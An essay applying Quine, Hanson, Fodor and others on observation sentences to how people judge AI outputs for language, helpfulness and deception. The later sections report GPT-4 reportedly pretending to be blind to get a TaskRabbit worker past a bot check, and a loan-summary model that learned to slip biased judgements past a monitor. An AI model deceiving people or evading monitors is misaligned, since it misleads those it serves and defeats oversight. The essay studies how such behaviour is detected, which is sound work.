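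In 1981, Quine tried to avoid the comparison between people by defining observation sentences for individuals first. A sentence was observational for one person if they gave the same verdict whenever the same receptors fired, and observational for a community if it was observational for every member. The philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that this doesn't guarantee agreement, because each member could be consistent but accept the sentence on different occasions from everyone else. Quine had already given an example, a fisherman's "I just felt a nibble," which each fisherman can settle for himself but not for the others.

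Donald Davidson suggested locating the stimulus outside the body, in the nearest cause that two people's responses share. If they both say "rabbit", that cause is usually a rabbit. Quine rejected this because he wanted to explain how people get from the triggering of their senses to talk about rabbits, and Davidson's proposal starts with the rabbit. Kemp adds that a sentence such as "It's dark" has no obvious object to serve as the shared cause.

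In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine stopped relying on shared stimulation. He kept the 1981 condition for individuals and added that all members of the group must agree when they witness the occasion. To judge whether somebody has witnessed it, we imagine ourselves in that person's position. The new definition rules out the fisherman's sentence but depends on our skill at imagining what other people perceive.

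Quine still had to explain why people with different nerves agree so reliably. In 1996 he proposed a "preestablished harmony" between their standards of similarity. If two people see a rabbit on Monday and another on Tuesday, each finds the two sights similar, even though different receptors fire in each person. Quine attributed this to natural selection. Animals expect similar experiences to be followed by similar outcomes, and those whose sense of similarity fitted their surroundings were better at catching prey and escaping predators. Humans have inherited much the same standards from common ancestors.

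Kemp accepts this explanation but thinks that Quine still lacks anything that two observers literally share. He proposes to replace the firing of receptors with what reaches the body from outside: the light, sound, heat, pressure and airborne chemicals in a thin layer around it, perhaps a centimetre deep, over a short interval. He records each piece of data in a form such as

$$\langle O, L, f, v \rangle$$

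Here $O$ is the sentence the researcher asks about, $L$ is a place on or near the body, $f$ is the force or substance present there and $v$ is the person's verdict. In one of Kemp's examples, these are "Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide and yes. A researcher would collect many such records from many people and keep the combinations that hold for, say, 95% of them. Kemp calls the result the sentence's stimulus field. An observation sentence is then one whose acceptance goes with a particular range of these conditions for all or most of the community. The definition therefore no longer refers to witnessing an occasion.

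The proposal works better for some senses than for others. The same water can feel cool to a warm hand and warm to a cold one, so Kemp suggests asking whether the water is warmer than it was a moment ago. For vision, he imagines a camera with a tiny opening, placed between a person's eyes. The camera can't detect what the person is attending to, which may be a distant bird even when a neighbour's placard fills most of the view. Kemp expects repeated trials to expose such cases as noise.

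Kemp's repair gives Quine something public to compare, but two people at the same scene still don't receive exactly the same input. If they see a rabbit from opposite sides, different patterns of light reach their eyes. Both patterns belong to the range that makes people say "rabbit", but the researcher discovers that range from people's verdicts. The stimulus field therefore records the agreement between observers without explaining it. Kemp leaves the explanation to evolutionary theory, much as Quine did.

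### Does theory change what people see?

All these definitions allow knowledge to affect which sentences a person can decide. Norwood Russell Hanson made a stronger claim in his 1958 book *Patterns of Discovery*. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the sun rise. Tycho believes the sun moves around the earth, and Kepler believes the earth turns. Hanson argued that in an important sense they see different things, although the same light reaches their eyes, and he called seeing "theory-laden".

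Quine replied to another of Hanson's examples, in which a physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees glass, metal and wires. In Quine's view, "That's an X-ray tube" is an observation sentence for physicists but not for everybody. If a dispute arises, physicists can fall back on sentences that any speaker with normal senses would accept. He thought this would work for all but a few reports, such as one about the smell of an uncommon gas.

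Quine later added that a sentence can be free of theory as a response to a situation but still be tied to theory through the words it shares with other sentences. A child learns "water" as a single response to a kind of situation, without any chemistry. The same word later appears in sentences about H₂O, and this connection allows the child's simple reports to support or undermine a chemical theory.

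Quine's reply shows how people with different theories can still find simpler sentences to agree on, but such sentences are less useful for testing theories. Everyone can accept "There is a glass object with wires", but it is almost useless for testing a theory of X-rays. The reply also leaves open whether the apparatus looks different to the physicist. Feyerabend thought it might, because he held that adopting a theory affects our experiences as well as our beliefs.

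Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed playing cards to people. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people confidently identified these as normal cards. With longer exposures they began to hesitate, and most eventually saw what was wrong. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognise a normal card, more than 10% of the odd cards were not correctly identified.

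The experiment is good evidence that expectations affect what people report after a quick look. It is weaker evidence that people with different theories see different worlds, because most people corrected themselves when they could look for longer.

In "Observation Reconsidered" (1984), Jerry Fodor argued that people with very different theories will usually see things in the same way. He accepted that the visual system makes assumptions when it interprets the light that reaches the eyes, but he argued that it can't use most of what a person believes. He relied on illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends. The line whose arrowheads point outwards looks shorter than the one whose arrowheads point inwards, even after we have measured both and know that they are equal.

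Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that training can change perception even if a single new belief cannot. People who wear lenses that turn the visual field upside down are helpless at first, but can move around normally after days or weeks of practice. Trained musicians hear structure in a piece that other listeners miss. Churchland also argued that assumptions built into everyone's visual system would not make observation neutral, because everyone would have the same bias.

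Fodor answered that these examples don't show that learning a theory changes perception. People adapt to the lenses by moving about and handling things, and musicians spend years listening as well as studying harmony. A fair test would be to teach one group music theory, give another group the same hours of listening without any theory, and compare what the two groups can hear.

The illusion is strong evidence that some appearances persist even when we know they are wrong, and Churchland's examples are good evidence that long practice changes what people can perceive. Churchland's point about shared bias also matters for the definitions in the table, because if everyone sees the two lines as unequal, the report "The top line is longer" can be false even though it is quick, unanimous and caused by the figure.

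### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward argued in "Saving the Phenomena" (1988) that scientists infer phenomena, the facts that their theories explain, from the data they observe. For example, scientists observe individual thermometer readings and infer from them that lead melts at about 327 °C, a fact that nobody observes. Philosophers had often written as if scientists observed such facts.

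Suppose that five readings of the melting point of lead are 327.1, 327.9, 327.3, 327.8 and 327.4 °C. Their mean is 327.5 °C, a value that nobody read off the thermometer. To treat the mean as an estimate of the melting point, we have to assume that the lead was fairly pure, that the thermometer was accurate and that the errors were as likely to be high as low.

Data and phenomena also differ in what can explain them. Each reading depends on many local causes, such as a draught, a speck of impurity or the angle from which somebody read the scale. A theory of metals can explain why lead melts at a certain temperature, but not why the third reading was 327.3. Scientists don't need to explain that reading, as long as they have good reason to think their procedure is reliable.

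In 1997, the philosopher James McAllister objected that the data alone don't determine which phenomenon to infer. We can describe any set of readings as a pattern plus some error, and countless patterns fit if we accept different amounts of error. From the five readings, we could infer a constant melting point with errors of up to 0.4 degrees, or a melting point that changed each time with no error. Researchers have good grounds for preferring the constant value if they have tested the thermometer on other substances and know that it varies by this much, but those grounds come from the other measurements, not from the five readings.

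## Where do judgements about AI outputs differ from perceptual reports?

A traveller asks an AI system about night trains and gets a reply in French. Anyone who knows what written French looks like can identify the language at once. It takes longer to decide whether the reply is helpful, and the reply alone may not show whether the system was trying to deceive the traveller. We can compare these judgements using the questions philosophers asked about observation reports: who can decide, in what situation, how quickly, and whether others would agree.

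Philosophers who connect AI with observation have mostly discussed topics other than human judgements about AI outputs. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) ask how far a science's theories shape the machine learning models its researchers use. They conclude that researchers can build such models fairly independently of theory but need theory to interpret the results. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) comes closer by arguing that AI benchmarks are designed instruments and not neutral readouts. Neither work tests human verdicts on AI outputs against the conditions for an observation report, so we have to make that comparison ourselves.

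### Three sentences

| | "The reply is in French" | "The reply is helpful" | "The system tried to deceive the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide? | Anyone who can recognise French | Depends on whose needs count | Unclear, because experts dispute what counts as trying |
| In what situation? | With the reply in view | With the reply, the request and facts about the user | With evidence of how the system behaves in other situations |
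| How quickly? | In a second or two | In minutes, or only after the user has acted on it | Perhaps never, from one conversation |
| Do nearly all agree? | Yes, apart from odd cases | Often not | Little evidence either way |

"The reply is in French" meets all four conditions among people who can recognise French, provided the reply is in front of them. Some cases are unclear, since a reply that says only "table" could be French or English. *Observation and Subjectivity in Quine* (Morick, 1975) quotes Quine's remark that remembering an observation isn't itself an observation. So when we later read "French" in a spreadsheet of labels, we are relying on a record of somebody's observation report.

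Whether a reply is helpful depends on who decides what counts as helpful. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that helpfulness has no standard definition. For a general assistant it can mean clearly trying to do what the user asked, while in education it can mean finding the best way for a particular student to learn. If a pupil asks for the answer to a homework problem, a reply containing only the answer does what the pupil asked but may teach them nothing.

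The main difficulty in judging "The system tried to deceive the user" is knowing the situation in which the system acted. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 reportedly pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, and that the full transcript isn't public. People who read only the lie might all agree that the model tried to deceive the worker, without knowing how much of the plan came from the researcher.

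### Looking and checking

In Quine's account, people accept or reject an observation sentence without further investigation. Many judgements about AI outputs don't meet this condition. A judge checking whether a reply gives the right maximum dose of a drug may have to look up the dose, however carefully they read the reply.

But perception depends on knowledge too. A physicist can recognise an X-ray tube at a glance, and a pharmacist may notice just as quickly that a reply lacks a warning about blood thinners. "This reply leaves out a necessary warning" could therefore be close to an observation sentence among pharmacists, although patients would have to check.

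Even the quickest reading relies on a great deal of learning. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) first used a program that searched replies for particular strings of text and signs of refusal. The program was right only 68.8% of the time, partly because it didn't recognise "not a real syndrome" as a denial, which a fluent reader would understand immediately.

People can judge some things about AI outputs as quickly and unanimously as they report colours, such as whether a reply is empty or written in capitals. Some reports about physical things are slow because they require checking, such as whether a tyre is losing air. Some statements therefore need checking and others don't, whether or not they are about AI.

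Evaluators can also turn part of a slow judgement into a quick one. They can ask what dose the reply gives and compare the answer with a published limit, instead of asking whether the dose is correct. Quine similarly describes scientists examining their data only far enough for informed witnesses to agree.

### Showing the same text again

Two witnesses may disagree about whether a cyclist went through a red light because a bus blocked one witness's view. The event is over, so neither can look again. Two judges of a chatbot's reply can both reread all of it, so a blocked view can't explain any disagreement between them.

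*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a taxonomy of reasons why judges disagree. Disagreements caused by carelessness, ambiguity or missing information count as noise, while others are subjective. Because the AI's reply stays the same, evaluators can test for each kind of noise. They can ask both judges to reread the reply, ask how they understood an unclear sentence, and show them the earlier conversation. A disagreement that remains after these checks is more likely to be subjective.

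*ToxiREX* (2026) had annotators examine their disagreements about online comments, all written by people. Depending on the question, the annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted answers they considered equally correct as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they disagreed about what a comment meant but accepted the other interpretation as valid. Some of this tolerance may have been politeness, since it is awkward to tell a colleague that they have misread something.

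A video of the cyclist can be shown again, just as an AI output can be reread, so repeatability is not unique to AI outputs. Judges who read the same text may still be in different situations, because they may have read other replies in a different order. Both may also be unaware of what the user already knew.

### Training people to give the same answer

In *On Protocol Sentences* (1932), Carnap imagines a machine that responds to the weather by displaying numbered disks. Disks 1 and 4 appear together in light rain, 1 and 5 in heavy rain, and 2 and 4 in light snow. We can write a dictionary in which 1 means rain, 2 means snow, 4 means light and 5 means heavy. Carnap treats a speaker of an unknown language the same way. If the man says "re bim" whenever it rains lightly, we can either translate his words or train him to say "it is raining lightly" instead.

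The guidelines that evaluators give to judges resemble this training. But Carnap's speaker could already tell rain from snow and only had to change his words, whereas a guideline for "harmful" may also change which replies a judge groups under that label.

Evaluators can also raise agreement after the judging. *MAFALDA* (2023) cites a study in which annotators marked propaganda techniques in texts. Their agreement, on a measure suited to marked passages, rose from 0.26 to 0.60 when the researchers added a step for reconciling differences. The annotators could evidently settle on common labels, but this doesn't show that new annotators would have chosen the same ones.

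Radiologists and birdwatchers also learn their labels from teachers, so training alone doesn't distinguish ratings from perceptual reports. But if a birdwatcher mistakes a chiffchaff for a willow warbler, which looks very similar, measurements of the bird can show the error. A biopsy can do the same for a radiologist who misreads a shadow on a scan. Judges of AI outputs sometimes have such a check, as when a calculator is used to test whether they have learnt to spot bad arithmetic. But if they have learnt a company's definition of "disrespectful", the only check may be whether their labels match those of the people who wrote the definition.

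The selection of judges can have a similar effect. Morick describes how Quine's definition could become circular. "Rabbit" would be an observation sentence because everyone in the community agrees about rabbits, and the community would include only people who agree about rabbits. In 1969, Quine used a separate test of membership, the ability to converse fluently. Evaluators can avoid the circularity by choosing judges for their training or experience. If they instead keep only the candidates who give the expected labels in a trial, high agreement in the main study partly results from the selection.

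### Can people see an intention?

Some judgements about what somebody has in mind are close to observation. Quine accepted that some observation sentences are about minds, because a parent teaching a child to say "It's raining" has to see that the child has noticed the rain. We can also tell that a man on a platform has realised his train is late from the way he paces, checks the clock and looks along the track. On Quine's account, we do this by imagining ourselves in the man's place. We need more background knowledge and guesswork the further the thought is from what anyone present could observe.

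People can judge what others are thinking from their words because people express their thoughts in similar ways. But an AI system can produce the same words as a worried person for different reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people often interpret ambiguous behaviour through familiar human categories such as beliefs and intentions. If all the judges do this, they may quickly agree on a wrong judgement.

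We can't see other people's intentions, but we have a lifetime of experience of how their behaviour relates to them. We have far less experience of AI systems, and it may not carry over from one model to the next. This is a reason to apply this standard to judgements about AI systems, even if it would be too strict for judgements about people.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A judge would have to establish that an AI is doing this. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learnt that whining gets it outside. A bluffing poker player acts on a belief about how the opponent will respond. They suggest testing whether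 the dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably repeating a learnt response.

The same uncertainty arises with a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might only have picked up a habit of writing critically about some applicants. Judges could all agree that the summaries were biased and still have no evidence about which explanation was right. The proof in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* implies that they would need to see how the model behaved when something changed.

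*Trilemma* (2026) defends words such as "deceive" on practical grounds. It reports that attributing a goal to an AI agent after the first half of a task makes the second half far easier to predict. It doesn't claim that the agent has human mental states, and it acknowledges that researchers often struggle to establish whether an agent acted intentionally. Prediction is a better test than agreement between judges, because a judge's forecast can turn out to be wrong in the second half of the task. But a habit can be as predictable as a plan, so a correct forecast doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone.

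### A difference of degree or of kind?

Quine thought that people can be more or less ready to accept a sentence on the spot. On this view, "The reply is helpful" differs from "The reply is in French" only in degree. Judging helpfulness takes more time, knowledge and facts about the user, but judges with enough of all three would agree.

The opposing view is that evaluation is different in kind, because some disagreements would remain even if everyone had complete information. The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a test in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that makes this idea more precise. The test is whether we can know in advance that people who disagree about a subject, except over vague cases, must have different information, poor conditions for judging or some fault in how they judge. This seems true of whether a reply is in French, but not of whether a joke is funny.

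Max Kölbel's "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as a case in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite and neither has made a mistake. Some philosophers doubt that such cases exist. They think "This joke is funny" means something like "This joke is funny to people with my sense of humour", so two people with different tastes aren't contradicting each other. Under either view, an agreement coefficient would count their different labels as a disagreement.

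David Hume took a middle position in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One thinks it is good apart from a taste of leather, and the other tastes iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume concluded that some critics notice more than others, and he took the joint verdict of the best critics as the standard. But he thought some differences in taste are blameless, such as preferring the poet Ovid at twenty and the historian Tacitus at fifty.

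Ratings of helpfulness seem to include both kinds of case. A judge who marks a reply down for a dangerous omission has noticed something that other judges should accept once they hear about it, but one who prefers a short answer to a complete one may just have different priorities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls helpfulness and honesty "thick" concepts, meaning they both describe and evaluate. This explains why more information can settle part of a dispute about helpfulness but not the rest.

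Lasting disagreement alone doesn't identify the evaluative part of a judgement. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people disagreed in stable and individually coherent ways about whether one sentence follows from another, a question that seems factual.

The view that judgements about AI outputs differ from perceptual reports in degree therefore explains a good deal, including most disputes about accuracy and safety that a missing fact would settle. It is less convincing when judges know all the relevant facts but weigh them differently. Disputes about deception may have another source. Smith and colleagues argue that a language model's beliefs and goals are at best difficult to establish and may be underdetermined. If they are underdetermined, even judges with identical values and all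 the available evidence might be unable to decide whether an output is deceptive.

### From one output to the system

Quine also explains how observation reports can test a general claim. He imagines mineralogists who suspect that an unfamiliar pink mineral has a certain chemical composition. If they are right, any piece heated above 180 °C should give off hydrogen sulphide. Quine calls a sentence of the form "Whenever this, that" an observation categorical. Nobody can observe that it is always true, but the mineralogists can heat a piece and smell for the gas, and one piece that gives off no gas refutes it.

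Some claims about AI systems take this form, such as "Whenever a user who takes a blood thinner asks for a painkiller, the reply warns against ibuprofen." Judges can check both parts of the claim in each conversation. But evaluators usually make a weaker claim, such as that the system gives the warning 95% of the time, and one failure doesn't refute that. A system that gives the warning 95% of the time would still fail three or more times in about 8% of 20-conversation samples.

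Generalisations about birds and minerals also go beyond what anyone has observed, so this difference is between single reports and general claims. It matters more for AI outputs because someone who labels a chatbot's reply "deceptive" is usually helping to decide whether the chatbot deceives people, whereas someone who says "It's raining" usually cares about the rain outside. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that claims about a system's behaviour, about its practical impact and about its internal causes each need their own kind of evidence.

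### What does agreement prove?

"It's raining" is an observation sentence by Quine's definition if nearly everyone who witnesses the weather gives the same verdict on it. Their agreement is also good evidence of rain, though not proof, since most people who look at the Müller-Lyer figure see its two equal lines as unequal.

Agreement about intelligence or intention is weaker evidence than agreement about what people can perceive directly. Summerfield and colleagues describe Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to answer arithmetic problems by stamping a hoof. The crowds could count the stamps, so their agreement about the number was good evidence. Many people also agreed that the horse could calculate, but it was responding to cues that its trainer gave without realising.

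Carnap's two ways of translating a report help explain the difference. When the man says "re", we can conclude that it is raining, or only that he is in the state that rain usually produces in him. The second conclusion is more reliable, but we usually want to know the first. Carnap did not have ratings in mind, but the same choice arises with them. If ten judges label a reply "deceptive", we can be fairly confident that it strikes people like them as deceptive. To conclude that the system tried to deceive someone, we also need evidence that this impression usually comes from attempts to deceive.

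How much each extra judge adds depends on whether the judges' errors have a common cause. Suppose each judge flags a share $h$ of deceptive transcripts and a share $f$ of honest ones. If their errors are unrelated, the odds that a transcript is deceptive after $k$ judges have all flagged it are

$$\frac{P(D \mid k)}{1-P(D \mid k)} = \frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)} \left(\frac{h}{f}\right)^k$$

Here $P(D)$ is the share of all transcripts that are deceptive. If $P(D)$ is 10%, $h$ is 80% and $f$ is 20%, one flag raises the probability of deception to 31%, two raise it to 64% and five to 99%. But if all the judges react to the same sinister phrases and so make identical mistakes, the probability is still 31% after five flags.

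Agreement can also be high when the test material is faulty. DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether models deceive, had a reported 97.1% agreement with human annotators. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the ground truth needed to tell whether a response was deceptive.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* checked its improved automatic labels against those of one of its authors, and the two agreed on 75 of 80 items. Of the other five automatic labels, two were too generous and three were too strict. The paper took this as a sign that there was no systematic bias, but five cases are too few to show that. If the author and the automated judge shared a bias, the resulting errors would be among the 75 items on which they agreed. The paper accepts that ground truth is constructed through observation and not simply given.

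Feyerabend requires that the situation help to cause the verdict. Evaluators can test for this by keeping the judges and instructions the same, changing the output, and checking whether the verdicts change as they should. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on automated detectors that read a model's internal activity. They wrote honest examples with surface features that often accompany deception, to see whether the detectors would wrongly flag them. Human judges could take the same test. If they all call a fictional villain's truthful confession deceptive, their agreement probably comes from the villain's tone.
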